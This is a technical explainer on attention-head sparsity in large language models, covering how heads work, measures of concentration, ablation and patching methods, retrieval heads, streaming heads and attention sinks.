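# Attention-head sparsity and functional role: streaming heads and retrieval heads in large language models

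## How an attention head works and how its role is tested

Attention heads are the parts of a large language model that carry information from one token (a word or a piece of a word) to another. Models contain hundreds or thousands of heads. Some draw almost entirely on the first few tokens and the most recent ones, while others pick up a relevant passage from far back in the text. A head's attention is sparser when fewer tokens receive most of it. Can we infer what a head does, and how robustly it does it, from this sparsity? Sparsity is easy to measure, but establishing a head's role takes experiments, which also have weaknesses.

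### From query to output

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls these vectors the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth a token's vector is the sum of its original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. It is usually followed by an MLP layer, which processes each token's vector separately. GPT-3 has 96 such pairs of layers, and only the attention heads move information between positions.

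Take one head at position $t$. It multiplies the current token's vector by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to get a query $q_t$. It multiplies the vector of every visible token $j$ by two further matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The query encodes what would be relevant at the current position, the key encodes what each token offers for matching, and the value is what the token passes on. The dot product of query and key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

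$$\alpha_{t,j}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_h})},\qquad o_t=W_O\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{t,j}\,v_j$$

Here $d_h$ is the width of the head, often 64 or 128. The sums stop at $t$ because the head cannot attend to later tokens. The weights are never negative and add up to one. Elhage and colleagues leave out the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, which only rescales the scores.

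Suppose the text is "Anna lost her", the head sits at "her", its width is 4 and its query is (2, 0, 2, 0).

| Token | Key | Dot product | Score (÷ 2) | Exponential | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | (10, 0, 0, 0) |
| lost | (1, 0, 0, 3) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | (0, 10, 0, 0) |
| her | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | (0, 0, 10, 0) |

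The weighted sum of the values is (8.44, 1.14, 0.42, 0). The matrix $W_O$ maps this sum to the dimension of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the vector at "her", which now includes a large contribution from "Anna". Halving all three scores would flatten the weights to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 without changing how the tokens rank. Larger gaps between scores therefore concentrate the attention more.

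### Where a head reads and what it writes

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the output only through the attention weights. Elhage and colleagues call this part of the head the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads. The OV circuit, made up of $W_V$ and $W_O$, determines what the head writes. One can isolate the OV circuit from the QK circuit by recording all the model's attention weights in one run, then running it again with those weights frozen.

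Sparsity measures that use only attention weights describe a head's QK circuit, which determines where it attends, but not its OV circuit, which determines what it writes. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, illustrate this with two heads in an example where the correct answer is "Yuki" and the clue in the text is "Eiffel Tower". Head A gives the clue an attention weight of 0.30, but what it writes has no bearing on the answer. Head B gives the clue a weight of only 0.08, yet adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki", the raw score from which the model computes that token's probability. Ranking by attention would therefore place A above B, even though B is the head that contributes to the answer.

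Attention weights can also overstate how much information a head moves. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads sometimes attend to certain tokens by default when nothing in the text matches the query. The value vectors at those tokens are small, so even a large weight moves very little information. The researchers therefore prefer to multiply each weight by the length of the value vector before looking at the pattern.

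### Previous-token heads and induction heads

Attention heads can work together because each head reads from a stream that earlier heads have written to. A previous-token head attends mostly to the token just before the current one and copies information about it to the current position. An induction head in a later layer uses that information. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again. The previous-token head has copied information about the first "Ada" to the position of "Lovelace". The induction head's query at the second "Ada" matches this information, so the head attends to "Lovelace" and makes it more likely as the next word.

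In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define an induction head by two properties it must show on repeated random tokens. The first is prefix matching, which means the head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. The second is copying, which means the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. To score prefix matching, they repeat a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and average the relevant attention weights. Because the tokens are random, a head cannot score well by relying on which words usually go together. Their score for previous-token heads is the average attention weight from each token to the one before it in ordinary text.

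The roles of previous-token heads and induction heads are hard to infer from their attention patterns. A previous-token head's pattern doesn't show that another head depends on it. Elhage and colleagues report that when there is no earlier copy of the current token, an induction head attends to the first token and does nothing. Its attention may therefore be sharply concentrated whether or not it is performing its function.

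### Stored keys and shared keys

A language model generates text one token at a time. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change during generation, so software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) gives the size of this cache, per layer and per text, as $2THd_h$ numbers: a key and a value of width $d_h$ for each of $H$ heads and $T$ tokens. With 32 heads of width 128 and a context of 100,000 tokens, each layer stores about 819 million numbers, which the hardware has to load again for each new token. Much of the practical interest in sparse heads comes from the prospect of reducing this storage and loading, since a head that can work with a few hundred tokens needs only their keys and values.

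In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) reduced the cache to $2TGd_h$ with grouped-query attention, in which each of $G$ groups of query heads shares one set of keys and values. They started with a T5 XXL model that had separate keys and values for each head, averaged the key and value matrices within each group, and trained the model for a further 5% of the original pretraining. With eight groups, the average score on summarization, translation and question answering was 47.1, against 47.2 for the original, and the time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds. With a single set shared by all heads, the model took 0.24 seconds and scored 46.6. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes the design as now "all but ubiquitous" in open models. Group sizes vary, and *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) lists one model in which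 32 query heads per layer share 8 sets of keys and values and another in which 28 share 4.

Sharing keys complicates the idea of a head's role. Each query head in a group still computes its own attention weights, but deleting a stored key removes it for the whole group, so methods that save memory tend to decide group by group. *CISA* (2026) selects one set of text chunks for all the query heads in a group, and each head computes its own attention weights over the selected tokens. *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) averages attention over the group to get one score for each stored token. If three heads in a group of four attend only to nearby text and the fourth attends to distant text, the average understates how much the fourth uses the distant tokens, and it loses access to them if they are deleted. When a paper assigns a role to a "head" in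 such a model, readers should check whether it means a query head or a group.

### The needle test and the passkey test

Researchers test whether a model can use distant text by hiding a short fact (the needle) in a long irrelevant text (the haystack) and asking for it. *KV Cache Compression, But What Must We Give in Return?* (2024) traces the first two widely adopted versions to Greg Kamradt and to Mohtashami and Jaggi. Mohtashami and Jaggi's version, the passkey test, hides a number among a few stock sentences ("The grass is green. The sky is blue.") that repeat throughout the haystack. In a typical protocol, from *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (2026), the passkey is a random integer up to 50,000 at a random position. The model gets 100 trials at each length from 500 to 4,000 tokens, and only an exact match counts.

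The passkey test is easy, and *LLM Maybe LongLM* (2024) observes that almost all language models pass it within the context length they can handle, possibly because the passkey sentence looks so unlike the filler around it. Failing the test is therefore much more informative than passing it. The needle test with real prose is harder. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran it with 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, ten insertion depths and three sets of questions, for about 600 trials per model. They also checked that the models could not answer from memory, because otherwise a correct answer would not show that a model had found the information in the text.

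A model can pass this test by finding the needle and copying it word for word. Gema and colleagues use NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the answer follows from the needle's meaning and may share no words with it. A head that matters for one kind of test may not matter for the other. Both kinds of test score the whole model, so linking a score to particular heads requires an intervention.

### Ablation

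Ablation removes a head's contribution to see what the model can no longer do. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of texts, which keeps what is common to those texts and drops what is specific to the current one. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a controlled zero-ablation experiment. Zeroing all the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their prediction of artificial token sequences to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before, but still better than chance. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. Without that control, the drop might have been due to losing that many heads, whichever they were.

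The size of the damage is harder to interpret. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that an ablation can insert false information as well as delete information. Later layers may go wrong because they receive a vector that belongs to another input, or a combination that never occurred in training. To separate the two effects, Li and Janson searched for the constant output that does the least harm. They tested it on GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation, so most of the damage measured by the usual methods came from the replacement values.

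The choice of ablation method also changes how heads rank. Li and Janson compared each method with one that takes the replacement from a matched sentence with different names. The rank correlation with that method was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for their own method. Of the two common choices, mean ablation looks like the better default. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reaches a similar view after finding that, under zero ablation, a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well.

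Papers also differ in what they replace. Gema and colleagues replace the head's query with an average, which changes where the head reads but leaves its OV circuit unchanged. Olsson and colleagues distinguish full ablation, where all later layers are recomputed, from pattern-preserving ablation, where the attention weights of all heads are held at their original values. If a previous-token head only affects where an induction head attends, removing it would seem to have no effect in a pattern-preserving ablation.

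An ablation can also miss a head that matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads, which contribute little until another head is disabled and then partly replace it. In one study it cites, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. So a small drop after removing a single head is weak evidence that the head did nothing.

### Activation patching

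Activation patching replaces a head's output with the output that the same head produced on a different prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the outputs of its heads.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the answer.
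3. Run the corrupted prompt again with one head's output restored from the clean run.

If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that head's output carries information that differs between the two prompts. The head may have nothing to do with what the prompts share, such as the fact that both call for a city. This makes the method more precise than ablation, which disturbs everything the head does at once.

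Heimersheim and Nanda call the procedure above denoising, and it tests whether a head's output is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse swap, noising, puts a corrupted output into the clean run and tests whether the head is necessary. When the model needs two heads together, restoring either one alone has no effect, so only noising reveals them. Only denoising reveals two heads that can each produce the behaviour alone, because corrupting one leaves the other working.

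The results also depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a word for a similar one with adding random noise to its embedding. They tested both methods on the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described for the Mary-and-John task in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which consists of 26 GPT-2 small heads in seven classes. Judged by the probability of the right answer, word swaps detected one of the three heads that copy the name to the end of the sentence, and noise detected none. Of the two heads that register a repeated name, noise detected one and word swaps detected neither. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces inputs unlike the model's training data. As tentative evidence, they report that one of the heads that register repetition largely stopped attending to the earlier name once they added noise. A head may therefore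 fail under noise because it is fragile or because the input no longer resembles text.

Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching results support claims about a model's behaviour only on the kind of text used in the experiment. If a head's role was established on one set of short English sentences, researchers need further experiments to test whether it has the same role on long documents or reworded questions.

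## What it means for a head's attention to be sparse

Papers on attention heads use "sparse" for at least four properties. A head may put most of its attention weight on a few tokens. A model may have only a few retrieval heads. An engineer may restrict some of a model's heads to the first and most recent tokens. A head's weight matrices may have a few dominant directions. A single paper often reports several of these properties, and a high value of one doesn't imply a high value of another.

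### Four meanings of one word

A head's attention is sparse, or concentrated, when a few tokens receive most of the attention weight, and diffuse otherwise. The difference is one of degree because the softmax function never returns an exact zero.

Retrieval heads make up a small share of a model's heads, but this doesn't mean that each one's attention is sparse. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats about 15% of the heads in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as retrieval heads, and some of these have very diffuse attention, as the paper's measurements below show.

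The experimenter chooses the streaming ratio. In *Autonomy-of-Heads*, Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026) define "sparsity" as one minus the share of heads that keep full attention. At 50% sparsity, half the heads can read only the first 128 and the latest 256 tokens. *LServe* (2025) scores each head by how much it needs distant text and reaches a "target sparsity of 50%" by setting the threshold at the median score. An experimenter could impose the same ratio on a model whose heads were all diffuse, though the model would probably perform badly.

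Low effective rank is a property of a head's weight matrices. It can be confused with sparse attention because Yang and colleagues describe a matrix with low effective rank as having a "concentrated" spectrum. That description concerns the head's parameters and doesn't depend on any input text.

| What is sparse | What a paper might report | Term used here |
|---|---|---|
| One head's attention weights | Low entropy | Concentrated, or sparse |
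| Retrieval heads in a model | 15% of heads retrieve | Few |
| Heads that keep full attention | 50% sparsity | Streaming ratio |
| Directions in a weight matrix | Concentrated spectrum | Low effective rank |

Papers on faster inference also use "sparsity" to mean the share of tokens or computation that a method skips. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 98.4% sparsity for a method that picks 2,048 tokens out of 128K. This figure depends only on the two token counts (2,048 is 1.6% of 131,072), so it would be the same for any head.

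### Measures of concentration

The usual measure is the entropy of the attention weights. For a head at position $t$ with $T$ visible tokens,

$$H_t=-\sum_{j}\alpha_{t,j}\ln\alpha_{t,j},\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=e^{H_t}.$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the weight and $\ln T$ when all $T$ tokens have the same weight. Dividing entropy by $\ln T$ gives normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1. The exponential of entropy gives the effective number of tokens, which is easier to interpret. For example, a head that puts 0.1 on each of ten tokens has an entropy of 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) and an effective number of ten.

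In *AdaRoPE*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a different effective number, $1/\sum_j\alpha_{t,j}^2$. It also equals 1 when all the attention is on one token and $T$ when attention is uniform, but squaring means that small weights contribute almost nothing. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on one of 1,000 tokens and spreads the rest evenly. The entropy formula gives 2.76 effective tokens and the squared formula gives 1.23, so numbers from papers that use different formulas aren't comparable.

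Another approach is to sort the weights from largest to smallest and count how many tokens it takes to reach 90% of the total. That count is the number of keys and values one would have to load to keep that much of the weight. One can also fix the number of tokens and report the weight they hold, as *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) does. *Inference-time sparse attention with asymmetric indexing* (2025) applies this to 100,000 keys, leaving out the first token and the 2,047 most recent ones. In most heads, the top 256 of the remaining keys cover most of the attention weight. The exceptions are the heads of layer 0, where the weights are much more even. Concentration therefore doesn't come only from heavy weights on the first token and the nearest ones.

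The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. With the weights sorted from smallest to largest, it is

$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{T}\alpha_{(k)}\,\frac{T-k+\tfrac12}{T}.$$

It is 0 for uniform attention and approaches 1 as the attention weight concentrates on one token. The Hoyer index also runs from 0 to 1 and, for weights that sum to one, equals $(\sqrt{T}-1/\sqrt{\sum_j\alpha_j^2})/(\sqrt{T}-1)$.

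Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six criteria, most of which they state in terms of wealth:

- Moving wealth from a richer person to a poorer one lowers sparsity.
- Multiplying everyone's wealth by the same factor leaves it unchanged.
- Giving everyone the same extra amount lowers it.
- Duplicating the whole population leaves it unchanged ("cloning").
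- Making one person vastly richer raises it.
- Adding people with no wealth raises it ("babies").

Only the Gini index meets all six criteria. The Hoyer index fails only cloning. Two Shannon-type entropies fail every criterion, but this doesn't show that the entropy of attention weights fails them, because one of the two squares the coefficients first and the other doesn't rescale them to sum to one. When weights do sum to one, moving some weight from a heavier token to a lighter one without reversing their order always raises ordinary entropy, as the first criterion requires.

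Concentration also depends on how a model was trained. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compares models trained on sequences of different lengths, measuring concentration with both entropy and a threshold on the attention weights. Models trained on longer sequences had more concentrated attention at every evaluation length, including 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. The same entropy may therefore be typical in one model and unusual in another.

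None of these measures depends on which positions receive the weight. Hurley and Rickard require that a measure of sparsity stay the same when the coefficients are reordered. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* notes that low attention entropy therefore "does not establish whether the attended positions are relevant".

### Measures of location

Mean attention distance is the average number of tokens between the current position and the tokens a head attends to, weighted by attention: $\sum_j\alpha_{t,j}(t-j)$. A second measure is the attention weight on the first token, which often acts as an attention sink. A third is the weight outside the streaming window, which is the total on all tokens except the first few and the most recent.

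The last measure depends on the size of the window, which varies greatly between papers. Yang and colleagues keep the first 128 tokens and the most recent 256, while Zhou and colleagues keep the first 4 and the most recent 8,192. A token 700 positions back falls outside the smaller window but inside the larger one, so a head that attends to it could count as distant in one paper and local in the other.

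Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured distance and entropy together in GPT-2 small, on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. On average 57% of the attention went to the first token, and in some heads more than 97%. Like Elhage and colleagues, they regarded this as default attention, and they excluded it from the analysis. Distance and entropy then had a moderate correlation of 0.61, which makes sense because a head that spreads its weight evenly will reach distant tokens too. But the head with the longest mean distance, 14.2 tokens, had one of the lowest entropies, 0.41. It attended to individual words in repeated phrases, which often lie far apart. The sentences averaged fewer than 28 tokens, so these distances are much shorter than those in a needle test.

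### Four heads with 1,000 visible tokens

Four hypothetical heads attend from the same position, each with 1,000 visible tokens. Head A puts 0.9 of its weight on the previous token, head B on the first token, and head C on a token 700 positions back. These three heads each spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 999 tokens. Head D gives every token the same weight. The streaming window in this example consists of the first 4 tokens and the latest 64, including the current one.

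| Measure | A: previous token | B: first token | C: 700 back | D: uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 6.91 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Effective number of tokens | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1,000 |
| Tokens for 90% of the weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 900 |
| Gini index | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Hoyer index | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0 |
| Mean attention distance | 51 | 949 | 680 | 500 |
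| Weight on the first token | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Weight outside the window | 9% | 9% | 99% | 93% |

A, B and C each have an entropy of $0.9\ln(1/0.9)+0.1\ln(9{,}990)=0.095+0.921$. About nine tenths of it comes from the small weights on the other 999 tokens. These weights also make the token count sensitive to its threshold, since one token is enough to reach 90% of the weight but 95% takes 501.

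Every measure of concentration gives A, B and C the same value, so concentration alone cannot distinguish streaming heads from retrieval heads. Restricting attention to the streaming window drops about 9% of the attention weight for A or B, which look like streaming heads, but 99% for C, which looks like a retrieval head that has found its needle. D's attention is diffuse, but the same restriction drops 93% of its weight, so diffuse attention doesn't show that a head can do without distant tokens either.

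Mean distance can also mislead, since head B has the longest of the four although the streaming window keeps nearly all of its weight. Leaving out the first token, as Vig and Belinkov did, removes this problem but changes B's concentration. B's other weights are all equal, so after rescaling, its effective number of tokens rises from 2.8 to 999. Whether B is sparse depends on whether the first token counts, so papers need to state whether they include it.

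The weight outside the window separates heads A and B from C and D, but telling C from D also requires a measure of concentration. Both numbers describe only where a head attends, not how much it adds to the residual stream. Head D might add almost nothing if the values of its thousand tokens largely cancel out, and then losing 93% of the weight would do little harm.

### What a longer context does to the numbers

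If the context grows to 10,000 tokens while A still puts 0.9 on the previous token and spreads the rest evenly, the measures disagree. A's effective number of tokens rises from 2.8 to 3.5, which suggests less concentrated attention, but its normalised entropy falls from 0.147 to 0.135, which suggests more. The Gini index stays at about 0.90, and one token still accounts for 90% of the weight. Mean distance changes most, from 51 to 501, but only because the evenly spread 10% of the weight now reaches ten times as far back. The weight outside the window rises only slightly, from 9.3% to 9.9%.

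This calculation assumes the weight on the previous token stays at 0.9. If the scores stayed fixed instead, the 9,000 extra tokens would reduce that weight to about 0.47.

Hurley and Rickard's cloning criterion shows why no measure is right for every purpose. Suppose a text doubles in length and each token's weight splits equally between two copies. The Gini index stays the same, because the same share of the tokens holds the same share of the weight, but the effective number doubles. The effective number is therefore more suitable for measuring how many keys and values a head needs, and the Gini index for comparing the shape of attention between short and long texts.

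Real heads respond to length in different ways. In Llama-3-8B, Wang and colleagues found that head 13 of layer 0 had an effective number in the hundreds that grew roughly in proportion to the context, while head 17 of layer 29 stayed between about 1 and 2. They argue from a simplified model that both can be appropriate, because a head that must pick out one needle needs a low and constant effective number at any length, while one that gathers statistics over the whole text needs a number that rises with length. Growing entropy therefore does not by itself show that a head is failing.

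A fair comparison between lengths must also keep the content the same. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) takes 100 passages and builds each input from the end of a passage, so a longer input only adds earlier text. The final 8K tokens are therefore identical at every length, and the last 16 serve as queries. For each query and head, the paper compares the entropy at a given length with the entropy at 8K. It averages the absolute differences so that heads that become more concentrated don't cancel out heads that become more diffuse.

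Yang and colleagues report that in Qwen2.5-7B, largely the same heads have a long average attention distance at context lengths from 4K to 100K tokens.

### How many tokens a retrieval head needs

The most direct evidence that retrieval heads differ in how concentrated their attention is comes from RTPurbo, a method Zhou and colleagues developed to speed up trained models. They insert the same short passage at the beginning and end of a long document and measure how much attention each head sends from the later copy to the earlier one. In Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, they treat the 210 highest-scoring of the 1,536 query heads as retrieval heads and give the rest a streaming window. During generation, a small trained selector picks tokens to cover 90% of each retrieval head's attention weight, and the head attends only to those tokens.

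For three retrieval heads, named by layer and head number, the selector kept these numbers of tokens:

| Head | 32K context | 64K context | 128K context |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2H19 | 4,540 | 10,468 | 9,858 |
| L24H25 | 13,836 | 24,621 | 39,614 |
| L43H31 | 55 | 21 | 42 |

At 64K, L24H25 needs more than a thousand times as many tokens as L43H31. All three are retrieval heads by the same test, so being a retrieval head doesn't imply concentrated attention. Between 32K and 128K, the number of tokens L24H25 needs nearly triples, but its share of the context falls from over 40% to about 30%.

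The order of the three heads is the same at all three lengths. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a head's tendency towards concentrated or diffuse retrieval is intrinsic and doesn't depend on the particular input. The table is thin support for such a general claim, since it covers three chosen heads and varies only the length of the text, not the type. Zhou and colleagues do report that heads keep similar retrieval scores across different documents, but those scores measure how strongly a head attends to an earlier copy, not how many tokens it needs.

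The number of tokens needed to cover most of a head's attention weight depends heavily on the query. When the current token was "Galápagos" in a long passage, reaching 90% of the weight took about 8,000 tokens. For a needle-in-a-haystack question, two tokens held 96.6%. A fixed token budget handles this variation badly. On a 64K needle test with several keys, RTPurbo scored 98.6 when the number of tokens could vary and 50.7 when it was fixed at 4,096.

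Doubling the share of retrieval heads from 15% to 30% brought almost no gain, but reducing it to 10% lowered the score on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 88.2 to 79.3. These results support the view that retrieval heads are few. However, they come only from Qwen3 models, which Zhou and colleagues had briefly retrained to work with the restriction.

In *From Rigid to Dynamic*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict the claim of stability. They divide heads into "rigid" ones, whose entropy stays below $10^{-5}$ throughout a text, and "dynamic" ones, which exceed that value somewhere. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same head could be rigid on one input and dynamic on another, so they argue that sorting heads in advance is unreliable.

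The two findings may be compatible. When a head's entropy is below $10^{-5}$, less than about a millionth of its attention weight falls outside the top position, so a tiny shift in weight can change the head's category without changing its rank. Xu and colleagues also computed entropy on a compressed attention matrix, in which a few summary vectors stand for each segment of text, so their values may not match those computed over single tokens. On present evidence, it is safer to treat a head's concentration as a tendency that varies with the query than as a fixed number.

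### Do heads differ in which tokens they prefer?

Wang, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *ProxyAttn* that heads attend to the same tokens more than their different roles would imply. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8K-token needle tests, took the 1,024 tokens that one head attended to most, and measured how much weight another head placed on them. Outside the first layer, the overlap was very high. They then ranked all tokens by their average weight across heads. This single ranking fitted individual heads well, and the heads differed mainly in how concentrated their weight was at the top of it.

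Wang and colleagues found that the heads still overlapped substantially after they removed the weight on the sink tokens and rescaled the rest. This suggests that the heads don't agree only because many of them attend to the first token.

They also tested the idea with a method that computes full attention scores for a few averaged "proxy" heads, uses them to rank blocks of text for all heads, and lets each head keep a different number of blocks. With a single proxy for all 32 heads, the Llama model averaged 90.2 on RULER, a collection of synthetic long-text tests, against 89.5 with full attention. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M needed about four proxies and scored 87.3 against 87.9, so the agreement among heads isn't equally strong in every model.

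ProxyAttn's result is good evidence that heads share a rough ranking of tokens, but it leaves open whether streaming and retrieval heads agree on the one or two tokens that decide a head's role. A list of 1,024 tokens is an eighth of an 8K text, so it has ample room for both the recent tokens and the needle. Two heads could put nearly all their weight on tokens from this list and still have no important token in common, as A and C do in the example above. The method also works with blocks and keeps at least 2,048 tokens in some settings, which makes small disagreements between heads harmless.

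### An early attempt to learn sparsity head by head

If concentration reflected a head's role, letting each head learn how sparse to be might reveal that role. Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) tried something close to this with translation models in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*. They replaced softmax with $\alpha$-entmax, a family of functions that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. (This $\alpha$ is a single number per head and is unrelated to the attention weights $\alpha_{t,j}$.) At $\alpha=1$, $\alpha$-entmax is softmax, and at $\alpha=2$ it is sparsemax, which readily produces zeros. For the scores of 3, 1 and 0 in the "Anna lost her" example, sparsemax gives weights of 1, 0 and 0, whereas softmax gave "Anna" only 0.844.

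Each head learned its own $\alpha$ between 1 and 2 along with the model's other parameters. Translation quality didn't fall, and on English to German the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 26.0 to 26.9. Most heads first moved towards softmax, but after about a thousand training steps some reversed direction and became sparser. In the encoder, which reads the source sentence, the final $\alpha$ values formed two clusters, one near 2 and one between 1 and 1.5.

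The learned $\alpha$ was a poor guide both to a head's role and to how concentrated its attention was. Some sparse heads had clear roles, such as one with $\alpha=1.91$ that joined the pieces of split words and placed 99% of its weight within the current word. But the four previous-token heads, which all attended mostly to the preceding token, had values of $\alpha$ as far apart as 1.18 and 1.91. The clearest mismatch was a head that linked question words to the question mark at the end of the sentence. Its $\alpha$ was 1.05, almost ordinary softmax, yet it put 99.5% of its weight on the question mark whenever the current token was a question word. Large gaps between scores can concentrate a head's attention whichever function turns those scores into weights.

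## Streaming heads, which attend to the first and the latest tokens

A streaming head can work with only the first few tokens and a window of recent ones. DuoAttention, a 2024 method for saving memory, introduced the name. Attention to recent tokens makes sense because the next word often depends on the words just before it. Attention to the first tokens is harder to explain, since they are often irrelevant to what the model is predicting.

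### Why attention collects on the first token

Softmax makes attention weights sum to one, so even when no token matches the query, a head adds some mixture of values to the residual stream. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, argue that models learn to put this surplus weight on particular tokens, called attention sinks. The first token is the easiest to train for this purpose because every later token can attend to it. This is the default attention that Elhage and colleagues observed, in which small value vectors keep the head's output small.

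Suppose a head attends to 1,000 tokens. The first has a score of 10 and a value vector close to zero, and the others all have a score of 0. The first token gets a weight of $e^{10}/(e^{10}+999)=0.957$. The other 999 share the remaining 0.043, so the head writes very little. If one of them had a score of 14 instead, it would get 0.98 of the weight, and the head would write its value at nearly full strength. The first token thus acts as a sink, and another token's score must be close to or above the sink's before the head writes much.

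Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how sinks form in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention layer applies a fixed linear map to it. An early MLP layer then makes a few entries of its vector very large. The model normalises each vector before the next attention layer, and these entries dominate the normalised vector. That vector is nearly the same whichever token comes first, so its key is nearly constant and heads can learn queries that match it. In each of seven models, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced these very large entries when placed first.

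Models can also form sinks in other ways. Sun and colleagues trained a model with a different normalisation that kept the entries small, and it still had strong sinks. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) identifies three components that produce the sink in GPT-2-style models, but finds that architectures lacking any one of them still develop sinks.

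### What happens when the first tokens disappear

Xiao and colleagues came across sinks while trying to run a model on endless text with a fixed amount of memory. The obvious method, window attention, keeps only the keys and values of the latest tokens. It fails once the first tokens drop out of the cache. The table gives perplexity on long books, with the cache size held constant for each model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

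| Model | Tokens in cache | No first tokens | First token kept | First four kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 2,048 | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 2,048 | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 2,048 | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Keeping the first four tokens restores all four models, but the damage from dropping them varies greatly. Perplexity rises about 350-fold in Llama-2-7B and by only half in Falcon-7B. In Llama-2-13B, tested on a single book of 65,000 tokens, perplexity fell from 5,158 to 5.40 when Xiao and colleagues kept the first four tokens, and to 5.60 when they replaced those four with line breaks. The position of these tokens therefore matters much more than their content, as one would expect if any first token ends up with nearly the same key.

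The example with 1,000 tokens shows why deleting the first token is so harmful. Without it, the weight on each of the others rises from 0.00004 to 0.001, 23 times as much. A head that wrote almost nothing now writes the average of 999 values at full strength. If many heads do this, later layers receive vectors unlike any that occurred in training.

Xiao and colleagues suspected that Llama-2 needs several sink tokens because its training texts began with arbitrary tokens. To test this, they trained two models with 160 million parameters, one with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text. That model reached a perplexity of 18.01 with its sink token and 1,023 recent tokens. The ordinary model needed the first two tokens of the text to reach 18.05. Without any initial tokens, perplexity rose to 1,235 for the model with the dedicated sink and 27.87 for the ordinary one, so the training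 had made the first model more dependent on its sink.

### The streaming mask

With $s$ first tokens and a window of $w$ recent ones, a head at position $t$ may attend only to

$$S_t=\{1,\dots,s\}\cup\{t-w+1,\dots,t\}.$$

The mask sets all other scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, and softmax divides the full weight among the tokens in $S_t$. The head needs $s+w$ keys and values however long the text is, and the computation for each new token also stays constant. With $s=4$ and $w=1{,}020$, a layer with 32 heads of width 128 stores about 8.4 million numbers, roughly a hundredth of what full attention needs at 100,000 tokens.

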